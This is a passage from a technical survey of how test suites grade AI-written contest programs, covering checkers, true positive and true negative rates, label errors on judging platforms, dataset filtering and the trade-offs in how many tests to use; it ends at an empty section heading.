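Even with a correct expected output, the grader needs a rule for what counts as a match. A character-by-character comparison can reject a program for one extra space at the end of a line. Comparing word by word avoids this and still distinguishes "1 2" from "12". Wang and colleagues provide eight ready-made comparison programs, including one for whole numbers, one that accepts YES and NO regardless of capitalization, and one that compares every character for problems where layout matters.

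Decimal numbers need a tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently. Li and colleagues treat numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001. If the right answer is 0.000004, a program that prints 0 will pass. If the answer is around a trillion, the tolerance is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in the usual 64-bit format, so a single rounding step can make a correct program fail. Wang and colleagues allow either an absolute or a relative error, with a limit of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Using relative error prevents these failures on large answers, but someone still has to choose a suitable limit for each problem.

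### Checkers for problems with several answers

Topological sorting can't be graded by comparing the output with a single expected answer, because a graph can have many valid orders. A graph with n points and no arrows has n! of them, which is 3,628,800 for 10 points and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20, too many to store. A checker only needs to read the graph and the candidate's list, then confirm that every point appears exactly once and every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one.

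Without a checker, a correct program fails whenever it picks a different order from the reference solution. This helps explain why some CodeContests suites reject nearly all correct submissions. Some studies, such as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), leave such problems out, but Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers.

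For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a third language model agent choose how to check outputs, in addition to the agents that write the generator and validator. It searches the problem statement for phrases such as "output any one of them". If there is only one valid answer, the agent picks a ready-made comparison. Otherwise it writes a checker, which receives the input, the candidate's output and the reference output. The reference output is useful when the answer must be the best possible. In a shortest-route problem, for example, the checker can confirm that the candidate's route exists and then compare its length with the reference route's.

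Wang and colleagues test the checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement as both the candidate's output and the reference output. If the checker rejects the sample, the agent gets the error and tries again. This catches some bugs, but a checker that only compared the two texts would also pass, even though it would reject every other valid answer. Wang and colleagues report that rejecting correct answers is the more common error among their checkers, and that the agent never gets some checkers right.

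Fu and colleagues measured how often a model writes a valid checker, using 700 problems that needed one. They counted a checker as valid if its pass rate on 100 test cases was above 95%. Only 334 of the first drafts were valid. After a model reviewed and repaired the drafts, 426 were valid, which left 39% of the problems without a valid checker.

*AutoCode* chooses its checker the same way as its validator, by keeping whichever of three drafts does best on 40 model-written cases. Each case contains a legal input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference output and the verdict the checker should give. In *CodeHacker*, a model generates outputs meant to fool a checker, both wrong ones that look right and correct ones that differ from the reference. A supposedly correct output can be wrong, so these cases use tiny inputs, and a second model must confirm the answer before the checker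 changes.

*Solvita* doesn't use the reference output, so an error in the reference solution can't affect the verdict. For problems with one answer, its checker computes that answer by brute force, and for the rest it tests the candidate's output against the conditions in the problem statement. Brute force is practical only for small inputs, and proving that an answer is the best possible can be as hard as solving the problem. *CodeHacker* uses human experts when checking an output is itself a hard problem, such as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. It needed their help with validators or checkers in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems.

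## Measuring a test suite by its true positive and true negative rates

Faulty validators, votes and checkers lead to wrong verdicts, so researchers can check for all three at once by running the finished suite on programs they already know to be correct or incorrect. Such programs are easy to find because contest platforms have judged millions of human submissions.

### What each rate diagnoses

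As formulas, the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) are

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\text{correct programs that the suite accepts}}{\text{all correct programs in the pool}}$$

$$\text{TNR}=\frac{\text{wrong programs that the suite rejects}}{\text{all wrong programs in the pool}}$$

The four example tests reject two of the three wrong programs for Backspace, so the TNR is 67%. Adding the test with s = abc and t = a raises it to 100%. If there are also two correct programs and the grader rejects one for printing "Yes" instead of "YES", the TPR is 50%.

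A low TPR points to faulty tests, since a correct program should pass every valid one. A low TNR means the tests cover too little. Neither rate is enough on its own, because a suite that rejects every program has a TNR of 100% and one that accepts every program has a TPR of 100%.

The diagnosis is not fully reliable, because a faulty test can also raise the TNR. *CodeHacker* reports an example from 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a checker. Removing the illegal inputs lowered the TNR from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. CodeContests+ has very few illegal inputs, and the effect could be much larger in a suite where a third of the tests are illegal.

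### The CodeContests+ measurement

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least 10 of each. This gave them 1.72 million submissions, or about 170 per problem. They ran both the old CodeContests tests and their own new ones on these submissions, which took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

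In the original CodeContests, over 4,000 problems, about two in five, had a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9. Their test suites rejected at least nine in ten programs, whether correct or incorrect, so the high TNR is not evidence of good tests. This pattern is much less common in CodeContests+. Its largest version has nearly twice as many problems that score well on both rates as the original. Its smallest version has over 80% more such problems than the original, with a quarter as many tests.

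Li and colleagues had reported that generated tests and filtering cut the "false positive rate" of CodeContests from 62% to 4%. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' much less favorable description of the dataset, because Li and colleagues examined programs that the suites had accepted and did not measure how many correct programs the suites rejected. A problem whose suite rejects every program can't enter such a sample, since it has no accepted programs.

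Suppose 60 out of 100 problems have sound suites and the other 40 have suites that no program can pass. An audit of accepted programs covers only the 60. It could correctly find that 4% of the accepted programs are wrong, but it would not reveal that the other 40 suites reject every correct program.

### The same suite under different measurements

If 4,000 of the 10,166 problems in the original CodeContests have a TPR of at most 10%, as Wang and colleagues report, the average TPR is at most 65%, even if all the other problems have a TPR of 100%. Other researchers have published much higher figures. The table shows two later measurements, with all rates in percent.

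| Suite | Cai and colleagues: TPR / TNR | *CodeHacker*, ordinary problems: TPR / TNR | *CodeHacker*, problems that need a checker: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.18 / 81.52 | 98.96 / 76.33 | 84.73 / 77.69 |
| TACO | not measured | 96.46 / 83.70 | 82.67 / 85.48 |
| HardTests | 68.06 / 89.17 | 98.33 / 79.25 | 86.56 / 75.37 |
| CodeContests+ | 83.84 / 89.35 (largest version) | 96.02 / 85.72 | 96.62 / 84.04 |
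| CodeContests-O | 89.37 / 90.89 | not measured | not measured |
| CodeContests++ | not measured | 95.86 / 96.31 | 96.38 / 96.05 |

CodeContests++ is CodeContests+ with the extra tests that the CodeHacker system produced.

The pools of submissions and the procedures differ considerably. Cai and colleagues used about 11 million submissions, after dropping the supposedly correct ones that failed a public test. The *CodeHacker* figures come only from C++ programs, on 2,000 randomly chosen problems, with repaired checkers where a problem needs one. They exclude every input that a repaired validator found illegal, so the 98.96% for CodeContests covers only the legal part of its tests. This fits Wang and colleagues' diagnosis that illegal inputs caused many of the wrong rejections.

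The gap between Wang and colleagues' result and Cai and colleagues' 85.18% is harder to explain. Dropping submissions that fail public tests would raise the TPR somewhat. Using checkers would also raise it, as Cai and colleagues found on every dataset. It is unclear whether the two together account for 20 percentage points.

HardTests has a TPR of 68% in one measurement and 98% or 87% in the other. Faulty tests or differences in the test environment are more likely to explain the lower rate than the suite's focus on edge cases, which Cai and colleagues suggest filters out valid solutions. An edge case can't make a correct program fail if the input is legal, the expected output is right and the time limit is fair. Rates like these are comparable only within one column, where every suite graded the same programs under the same conditions.

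### Perfect scores on the pool used for tuning

*AetherCode* reports a TPR and a TNR of 100%. Its 456 problems come from university contests and school olympiads. Its pool has over 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong per problem. A generator and a validator produced the first tests, and people checked the validators. Then 67 experienced competitors wrote more tests to make the wrong solutions in the pool fail.

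The perfect TNR therefore shows that the competitors finished their task. It is like a model's score on its own training data. Someone could reach 100% by writing one narrow test for each wrong program in the pool, but a program with a new mistake might still pass. Giving the competitors half of the wrong solutions and scoring the suite on the other half would produce a fairer estimate.

*AetherCode* acknowledges that a TNR of 100% may not be enough when a problem has fewer than 50 wrong solutions, so a review team also audited the tests for every problem. Each reviewer had at least three gold medals from ICPC contests. The audit may well catch gaps that the wrong solutions don't reveal, but it doesn't produce a rate.

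The CodeHacker system also writes its tests against particular programs. It starts with a submission that the official tests reject but a dataset's own suite accepts. A language model reads the code, tries small inputs on it and writes a generator for an input that should break it. The attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, a standard solution handles it correctly and the submission fails. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the model, 64.83% of the attacked submissions failed, compared with 23.76% when the model's reasoning mode was off.

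Adding these attacks raised the TNR of CodeContests+ from about 85% to about 96%. The attacks targeted the same kind of submissions that the TNR counts, so new wrong programs may not fail the tests as often. Some attacks are very specific, such as those against programs that compare long strings by computing a number from each and checking whether the numbers match. CodeHacker can construct two different strings that give the same number, but a program that uses another formula would probably compute different numbers for them.

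The same doubt applies less strongly to CodeContests-O, because its pool has hundreds of wrong submissions per problem. A generator written to catch many different mistakes is less likely to work only on the submissions in that pool.

### How many accepted programs are correct

Someone who sees a program pass wants to know how likely it is to be correct, and neither rate answers that directly. The answer also depends on $p$, the share of all candidates that are correct. Out of all candidates, a share of $\text{TPR}\cdot p$ is correct and accepted, and a share of $(1-\text{TNR})(1-p)$ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

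$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+(1-\text{TNR})(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 programs and a suite with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90.

| Correct programs among the 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Pass rate (share of programs accepted) | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (p = 0.5) | 475 | 50 | 52.5% | 90% |
| 100 (p = 0.1) | 95 | 90 | 18.5% | 51% |
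| 20 (p = 0.02) | 19 | 98 | 11.7% | 16% |

Every row uses the same suite, which is fairly reliable for a model that gets half its programs right, but most of the programs it accepts from a weak model are wrong. The suite also understates the gap between the models. The best of the three writes 25 times as many correct programs as the worst, but its pass rate is only 4.5 times as high.

He and colleagues measured this share directly and call it precision, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. They also measured recall, which is another name for the TPR. Three models each wrote 10 programs for each of 1,253 problems. The true verdicts came from AtCoder's official tests and from Codeforces itself. The precision of the HardTests suites was as follows, with difficulty rising from left to right.

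| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95% | 95% | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93% | 91% | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 94% | 82% |

On the hardest problems, the TPR is between 94% and 96% for all three models, so it can't explain the differences in precision. Much of the difference probably comes from the share of each model's programs that are correct. For example, if the suites accepted 2% of the wrong programs from every model, the smallest model's precision of 56% would mean that 2.6% of its programs were correct, and GPT-4o's precision of 82% would mean that 8.8% were.

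### Recovering the true share from a pass rate

If the two rates are known, the pass rate $q$ can be corrected. Since $q=\text{TPR}\cdot p+(1-\text{TNR})(1-p)$, solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-(1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

With the suite from the earlier table, a pass rate of 18.5% gives (0.185 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 10%, which matches the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

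The formula fails if TPR and TNR add up to 1, because the suite then accepts correct and wrong programs equally often and the pass rate doesn't depend on $p$. For example, a suite with a TPR of 0.1 and a TNR of 0.9 accepts 10% of the programs from any model, good or bad. The 4,000 broken CodeContests problems have suites that are at or near this point, or that accept hardly any programs.

When the pass rate is low, small errors in the TNR also have a large effect on the estimate of $p$. A pass rate of 11.7% gives $p$ = 2% if the TNR is 0.90, 4.3% if it is 0.92, and slightly below zero if it is 0.88. A negative estimate means that the rates don't fit the programs or that the sample was too small.

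Correcting pass rates with a TPR and TNR averaged over many problems can also mislead. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, one with a perfect suite and one with a suite that rejects everything. The average TPR is 0.5 and the average TNR is 1. Now take two models, one that always solves only the first problem and one that always solves only the second. Both solve half the benchmark, but their pass rates are 50% and 0%, which the formula corrects to 100% and 0%. Correcting each problem separately would work for the first problem but not for the second, where the formula's denominator is zero.

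### When the platform's verdict is wrong

The platform verdicts behind these measurements also come from test suites, which sometimes give wrong verdicts. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems. They found wrong solutions on 43.4% of the problems and 3,440 bugs in total. If each bug belongs to a different solution, about 0.6% of the solutions were wrong. For 88.2% of the wrong solutions, the official tests had executed every line of code, so line coverage, a common measure of how thorough tests are, would not have shown that the tests were inadequate.

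*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) cites that study and adds evidence from Codeforces, where contestants can earn points by "hacking" a rival's submission. A hack is an input that breaks a program after it has passed the predefined tests. The paper counts 393,382 successful hacks. Most hacking happens during a contest or within 12 hours of its end, so this count is better evidence about early verdicts than about the final labels in a dataset.

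Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026; not the group behind VeriContest) report a more careful audit in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. They gave coding agents the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 AtCoder problems, had them write tests, and ran the tests on 20,375 accepted submissions. With the tests from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, 729 submissions failed reproducibly.

Of the 729 failing submissions, 589 were wrong, or 2.9% of the pool. The expected outputs came from agreement among eight accepted solutions, but in 125 cases a vote among 80 accepted submissions favored the failing program's output. All but two of these cases came from a single problem. Another 15 programs had failed only because of rounding. All five agents together found 906 wrong submissions, or at least 4.4% of the pool. Human reviewers checked 203 of the findings and overturned none.

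Errors at this rate limit the TPR a good suite can reach. If 2.9% of the programs labelled correct are really wrong, a flawless suite will reject them and score 97.1%. If 4.4% are wrong, it will score 95.6%. A suite can therefore get better while its measured TPR falls. *CodeHacker* gives this explanation for its own results, in which added tests lowered the TPR of CodeContests+ from 96.02% to 95.86% on ordinary problems and from 96.62% to 96.38% on problems that need a checker.

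That reading is plausible, but bad tests can also lower the TPR. In the AtCoder audit, the expected output or the comparison was at fault in 140 of the 729 failures (19%). Xie and colleagues also discarded 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 they confirmed as wrong. Without such checks, nobody can tell how much of a fall in TPR is an improvement.

Label errors also cast doubt on a TPR of exactly 100%. *AetherCode* has at least 2,280 solutions labelled correct, at 5 per problem. If 2.9% of them were wrong, as on AtCoder, *AetherCode*'s suites would have accepted about 66 wrong programs. The true number may be much lower, since the tests at major contests are probably better than average.

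Even well-known competitions accept some wrong programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two submissions that got full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad but failed on new inputs. One solves a problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors, but then runs a loop whose length is the square of the number of cows in the largest group with the same strategy. If all 200,000 cows have the same strategy, the loop is 40 billion steps long and the program runs out of time. The other submission prints a wrong answer.

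Platforms also reject programs whose logic is right. *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* (2016) describes a tool that analyses student programs without relying on tests. The tool verified the logic of 12 submissions that the contest site CodeChef had rejected, and the paper attributes the rejections to output formatting or custom input and output code. The tool also found faults in 265 submissions that CodeChef had accepted. Some of these, such as an unnecessary initialisation, may never change the output, so the number of wrong programs could be smaller.

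Labels can also depend on the conditions of the original run. Xie and colleagues reran AtCoder's official tests on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected. When only wrong outputs and crashes counted as failures, the official tests rejected 93.6% of the submissions. Most of the rest had exceeded the time limit, which this count ignored. Under the same rules, the agents' suites rejected between 91.9% and 93.2%, nearly as many as the official tests that had produced the labels.

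### Human mistakes and model mistakes

CodeContests+, CodeContests-O, CodeHacker and AetherCode use pools of human submissions, but their test suites are meant to grade programs written by models. He and colleagues found that wrong programs from their three models failed for being too slow more often than wrong human programs did (30.0% versus 14.9%).

Suppose a suite rejects 95% of the programs that print wrong answers but only 50% of the slow ones. Its TNR is 88% on the mix of mistakes found in human-written programs and 82% on the mix found in model-written ones. Using the human figure to correct a model's pass rate would therefore overestimate how many of the model's programs are correct.

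People may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. He et al. ran their suites on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. On the hardest problems, precision was 64% and the TPR was 89%. The suites must therefore have accepted about 50% of the wrong submissions if half of all submissions to those problems were correct, but about 6% if only a tenth were. We can't tell from precision alone which figure is closer, so it can't replace the TNR.

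### How much a small pool can prove

If a suite rejects all 10 of 10 wrong programs, its measured TNR is 100%. But a suite with a true TNR of 74% would also reject all 10 about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 5% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any true TNR of 74% or higher. For a perfect score on $n$ programs, the lower limit is $0.05^{1/n}$, and the same formula applies to the TPR.

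| Programs in the pool | Lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | Fewest correct solutions per problem in *AetherCode* |
| 10 | 74% | Fewest of each kind per problem in the CodeContests+ study |
| 20 | 86% | Fewest wrong solutions per problem in *AetherCode* |
| 50 | 94% | Size below which *AetherCode* doubts a perfect TNR |
| 100 | 97% | Most of each kind per problem in the CodeContests+ study |

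These limits apply to a single problem. An average over thousands of problems is much more precise, so a dataset can have a well-measured average TNR even if nobody knows which of its suites are weak.

The calculation also assumes that the programs in the pool are independent draws from the programs the suite will later grade. Contestants often submit a slightly changed version of a program that has just failed, and many people misread a problem in the same way. A hundred wrong submissions may therefore contain only a few different mistakes, in which case rejecting all of them is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

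## Filtering tests and problems, and how many tests are enough

Researchers who build datasets cannot inspect thousands of test suites by hand, so they use rules to decide which problems and tests to keep. The simplest rules, such as a minimum number of tests, need only the suite itself. Other rules compare the suite's verdicts on labelled solutions with the labels, which sometimes contradict the verdicts.

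### Minimum counts and different outputs

For the validation and test sets of CodeContests, the AlphaCode team kept only problems that had at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different outputs among them. Examples printed in the problem statement did not count towards the five, and the rule did not apply to training problems.

Requiring two different outputs stops a program from passing by always printing the same thing, such as NO in Backspace. It doesn't stop slightly less trivial programs. Suppose a suite has 199 tests with the answer NO and one with the answer YES, in which s and t are the same string. The suite meets the rule, but a program that prints YES only when s equals t will pass.

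Requiring at least five tests makes it harder for a wrong program to pass by luck. A program that answers a yes-or-no question at random passes one test half the time, but passes all five only about 3% of the time. However, AlphaCode can write a million candidates for one problem, and if just 1,000 of them guessed at random, about 31 would pass. A high average number of tests doesn't prevent this, because a dataset can have 300 tests for some problems and only three for another.

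Five tests per problem is still a common minimum. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the contest-solving model DeepCoder in 2025, after finding that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets gave misleading rewards. They kept a problem only if its official solution passed every test and, according to *CodeScaler* (2026), only if it had at least five tests. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) describes a training set that leaves out the examples from the problem statements and drops problems with fewer than five tests, because so few tests are more likely to accept wrong programs. *CodeScaler* reports that another dataset, rStar-Coder, has a higher minimum of 50 generated inputs for its synthetic problems. Such a minimum is easier to meet when a generator can produce as many inputs as needed.

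Requiring at least five tests removes only the weakest suites. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports wrong programs that pass all the tests selected for DeepCoder but fail the official ones. Checking the tests against the official solution can reveal a faulty test but not a missing one, so it doesn't help with this problem.

### Thresholds on the suite's verdicts

If a problem has labelled submissions, a researcher can filter by TPR and TNR instead of counting tests. Wang and colleagues selected the problems on which both rates are at least 0.9 and called this subset CodeContests+HQ. They also published both rates for every problem so that others can choose their own minimums. A minimum TNR alone would admit the thousands of CodeContests problems whose suites reject nearly every submission.

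The limit is less reliable for problems with few submissions. With 10 correct submissions, the minimum in the study, a suite can reject at most one and still have a TPR of at least 0.9. The table shows how often suites with different true TPRs would meet this limit if the submissions were independent.

| True TPR | Meets the limit with 10 submissions | Meets the limit with 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
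| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 95% | 91% | 99% |

With 10 submissions, a suite that rejects one correct program in five has a better than one-in-three chance of passing the filter, and a good suite has a 9% chance of being excluded. The measured rates of the selected problems will also be somewhat too high on average, because some suites passed by luck.

When problems have no labelled submissions, some researchers filter them by how often a model solves them. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) filters by an estimate of pass@16 to avoid test suites that reject correct code. To build its training set, *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* has a small model write eight programs per problem and drops any problem where all eight pass or all eight fail, mainly to keep problems that the model can learn from. This and the other filters leave 6,753 problems.

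The filter can't distinguish broken suites from hard problems, because a model may fail every time in either case. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time, and the filter will discard a good problem. It will also keep many bad ones, because it removes only problems with uniform results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of tasks from software repositories, points out that the labelling errors that affect training are in tasks where some attempts pass and others fail.

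### From 12,275 problems to 2,723

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe their filtering in unusual detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They wanted to train models to write faster programs, but the CodeContests tests were too small to show differences in speed and too weak to reject many wrong programs. So they rebuilt the dataset with two sets of new tests, one for correctness and one with large inputs for measuring speed.

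| Step | Problems removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with CodeContests | | 12,275 |
| Remove overlaps with evaluation benchmarks and unclear statements | 807 | 11,468 |
| Require both correct and wrong solutions in Python | 4,762 | 6,706 |
| Rerun the solutions on the original tests | 2,778 | 3,928 |
| Add correctness tests, then filter tests, solutions and problems | 867 | 3,061 |
| Keep problems that survive every later filter on the new tests | 83 | 2,978 |
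| Require that some tests of both new sets remain | 255 | 2,723 |

The correct solutions supply the expected outputs, and both correct and incorrect solutions are needed to measure the suite's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). This requirement removes more problems than any other, partly because Chambon and colleagues used only Python solutions, while most contestants write C++.

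The new inputs come from generators written by a language model, which sees the problem statement and one verified solution. Each generator produces 15 inputs. Chambon and colleagues accept the batch only if at least two of up to ten verified solutions print the same outputs on all 15. They obtained 430,215 correctness tests this way, then filtered at three levels:

1. **Tests.** They remove a generated test if more than 20% of the correct solutions run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or print a wrong output. They start with the worst tests and remove at most 25% of a problem's generated tests for timeouts, then at most 30% of the remainder for other failures. At least half of the generated tests therefore stay.
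2. **Solutions.** A solution labelled correct stays only if it passes all the remaining tests. A solution labelled wrong stays only if it fails at least one.
3. **Problems.** A problem stays if it has at least five correct solutions left, has lost at most 25% of its correct solutions, and has a false positive rate below 5%.

Chambon and colleagues calculate the false positive rate over all the wrong solutions each problem had before the second step. If they counted only those left afterward, the rate would be zero for every problem, because the second step deletes every wrong solution that passes.

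### A bad test or a wrong label

A solution labelled correct can fail a new test for several reasons, and the failure looks the same in each case. The test may be illegal or too slow, or the solution may have a bug that the old tests missed. The problem may also have several valid answers, and the solution may have printed a valid answer other than the expected one.

The thresholds resolve the conflict according to how many solutions fail. For example, some correct solutions might print an unexpected output on just one new test.

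| Share of correct solutions that fail | What the filters do |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Keep the test and discard the solutions |
| Between 25% and 40% | Discard the problem |
| Above 40% | Discard the test and keep the solutions |

This is a reasonable assumption, because a faulty test is likely to fail many correct programs at once. But if half of the accepted solutions share a bug, the filters delete the test that exposes it. And if only 10% of the correct solutions fail on an illegal input, the filters keep that input and those solutions are dropped from the dataset.

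Chambon and colleagues looked at a random sample of 300 problems to see what the new tests did before any filtering. They had generated tests for 257 of them.

| | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positive rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median false positive rate | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems with a false positive rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Problems with a false positive rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
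| Mean TPR | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The suites now accept about a quarter as many wrong solutions as before, but they also reject 10% of the solutions labelled correct. Mislabelling probably doesn't explain all of those rejections. In the AtCoder audit described earlier, Xie, Xie and colleagues confirmed errors in only about 4% of accepted submissions, although that was a different platform with different tests.

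The fall in TPR is also concentrated in a few problems. The TPR did not change on 121 problems. It fell by more than 25 percentage points on 34, including 20 where it fell by more than 50. Those 34 problems account for at least half of the total fall. Among all the problems with a lower TPR, the median fall was 6.4 points, which is much easier to explain by a few mislabelled solutions.

Manual checks on a smaller sample found examples of both explanations. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 wrong solutions that had passed before and three solutions labelled correct, which Chambon and colleagues concluded were buggy. On another, 15 of 17 correct solutions failed because the inputs were too large for them to finish in time. On a third, an input broke the problem's rules and the true positive rate dropped to 48%. The false positive rate fell to zero on all three, so that rate alone would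 have made them all look like successes.

They also found cases that the thresholds could not settle. One problem had 11 correct solutions, nine of which failed the new tests. Removing as many tests as the caps allowed did not resolve the disagreement, so they dropped the problem without deciding whether the solutions or the tests were wrong. They suggest a finer method could look for groups of solutions that fail together and groups of tests that reject the same solutions. If several quite different tests reject the same few solutions, those solutions probably share a bug. If a single test rejects many otherwise reliable solutions, the test is more likely to be wrong.

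Chambon and colleagues trust the original tests too much. They reran the solutions on those tests and removed the "correct" label from any that failed, and they let no later filter remove an original test. But the original tests include the mutated ones from CodeContests, about a third of which are illegal according to Wang and colleagues. Many of the 2,778 problems lost at this step may therefore have had correct solutions that failed bad tests. The mean TPR starts at 99.99% because the solutions that failed had already lost their "correct" label.

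### The trade-off in numbers

Adding tests can only make a suite stricter, so the suite accepts fewer wrong programs but also rejects more correct ones. Suppose a wrong program fails on 2% of possible inputs, and each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program. If the tests are independent, a suite of $n$ tests accepts the wrong program with probability $0.98^n$ and rejects the correct one with probability $1-0.999^n$.

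| Number of tests | Wrong program accepted | Correct program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 10% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 33% |

When half the programs are correct, the suite makes the fewest total errors at about 156 tests, where it accepts 4% of the wrong programs and rejects 14% of the correct ones. If only one program in ten is correct, the best number rises to about 270, because there are more wrong programs to catch. The best number of tests therefore depends partly on how often the model being graded writes correct programs.

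Making tests more reliable helps more than fine-tuning how many to use. If the chance that a test wrongly rejects a correct program falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, a suite of 200 tests rejects only 2% of correct programs instead of 18%, and still accepts only 2% of wrong ones. Once tests are reliable, adding more causes few extra wrongful rejections, so the main drawback is the time they take to run.

Random tests are much less likely to catch rarer bugs. A program that fails on only 0.1% of inputs passes 200 random tests 82% of the time, and getting this down to 5% would take about 3,000 tests. A single test written for that bug would work better, such as testing the number 2 in the problem about sums of two positive even numbers.

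### Why similar tests add little

One generator may print hundreds of inputs of the same type, like the random Backspace strings that almost always give the answer NO, so real tests are not independent draws from all possible inputs. Suppose there are ten types of input, and a bug affects half of the inputs of one type and none of the others. A suite of 200 tests drawn only from the other nine types will never catch the bug. A suite of 20 tests, two of each type, will catch it 75% of the time, and a suite of 50 tests, five of each type, will catch it 97% of the time.

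Faulty tests aren't independent of one another either, and a test with a wrong expected output usually rejects every correct program. If one test in 1,000 has such an output, the table's 18% means that 18% of the 200-test suites reject every correct program and the rest reject none. A filter can then fix the dataset by removing the bad problems. It couldn't do so if every suite rejected 18% of correct programs, although the average TPR would be 82% in both cases.

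*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) uses a table of wrong programs and tests to analyze redundancy. The table below covers the three wrong Backspace programs and the four example tests, with 1 for a failed test and 0 for a passed one.

| Wrong program | ababa, ba | ababa, bb | aaa, aaaa | aababa, ababa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is t a subsequence of s? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always NO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
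| Does s end in t? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last tests reject the same program, and the test with aaa rejects none. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns such that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, which is 2 here. You never need more tests than the rank to reject every program the full suite rejects. The first two columns, for example, are independent, so every other column is a weighted sum of them. A program with zeros in both must then have zeros in its whole row, so any program that fails the full suite must fail at least one of the first two tests.

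Sometimes fewer tests are enough, since one test might reject every wrong program alone. The limit applies only to the programs in the table, so the choice of wrong programs matters. For example, a program that answers YES whenever t is at most half as long as s passes the first test and fails the last, so the two tests are not duplicates once that program is included. Solving the full selection problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast exact method, so the paper uses an approximation to build a small and varied benchmark.

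Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, put a number on the overlap. They train one model to write both programs and tests, and found that tests sampled from the model tend to cluster around the most likely inputs. If $k$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their pass/fail results, they estimate the effective number of tests as

$$k_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

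With a correlation of 0.1, 25 tests are worth about 7 independent ones, 200 tests are worth fewer than 10, and no number of tests is worth more than 10. With a correlation of 0.01, 200 tests are worth about 67.

The formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average. It is only a rough guide to how many wrong programs pass the suite, because a suite rejects a program after a single failure. Correlation between tests isn't always a bad sign. Two tests that each reject every wrong program and accept every correct one are perfectly correlated, and both are excellent, though only one is needed.

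Nunez and Najafirad have the model write 32 tests for each problem, and they keep only 16 to get more variety from the same number of program runs. They rank invalid tests lowest, followed by tests whose input duplicates another's, and then tests that pass and fail exactly the same programs as another test. They compare the tests on only 16 programs at a time, all written by the same model, so a discarded test might have caught a bug that none of those programs had.

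### What happens when researchers add tests

CodeContests+ has five versions, which average 25, 44, 62, 80 and 98 tests per problem and differ only in how many times Wang and colleagues ran each generator command. Each larger version had more problems with both a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9, and the same was true at other thresholds.

However, going from 25 tests to 98 increases the number of qualifying problems by at most about 11%. The smallest version already has over 80% more qualifying problems than the original CodeContests, and the largest has not quite twice as many as the original.

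The likely reason is that the added tests are similar to the first ones, since a new seed changes the random numbers but not the type of input. If none of the commands for a graph problem produces a long chain, running them five times will rarely help. CodeHacker's targeted tests, by contrast, raised the TNR of the same dataset by about 11 percentage points. Despite the doubts about that figure, it suggests that new types of test help more than new seeds.

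Every model's score on *OJBench* falls as the number of tests grows. There is some reason to think that the additional tests were catching real mistakes, because they come from the contest organisers and the benchmark leaves out problems on which correct submissions failed. Faulty tests could still be part of the cause. The benchmark's 232 problems have an average of 32 tests each. The average is 17 for problems from China's national olympiad and 64 for those from ICPC contests.

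More tests also take more computing time, and training requires far more verdicts than a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests for training and more for benchmarks. For training, a varied suite of 25 tests may well be a better use of the same computing time than 100 tests from the same commands.

### What filtering costs

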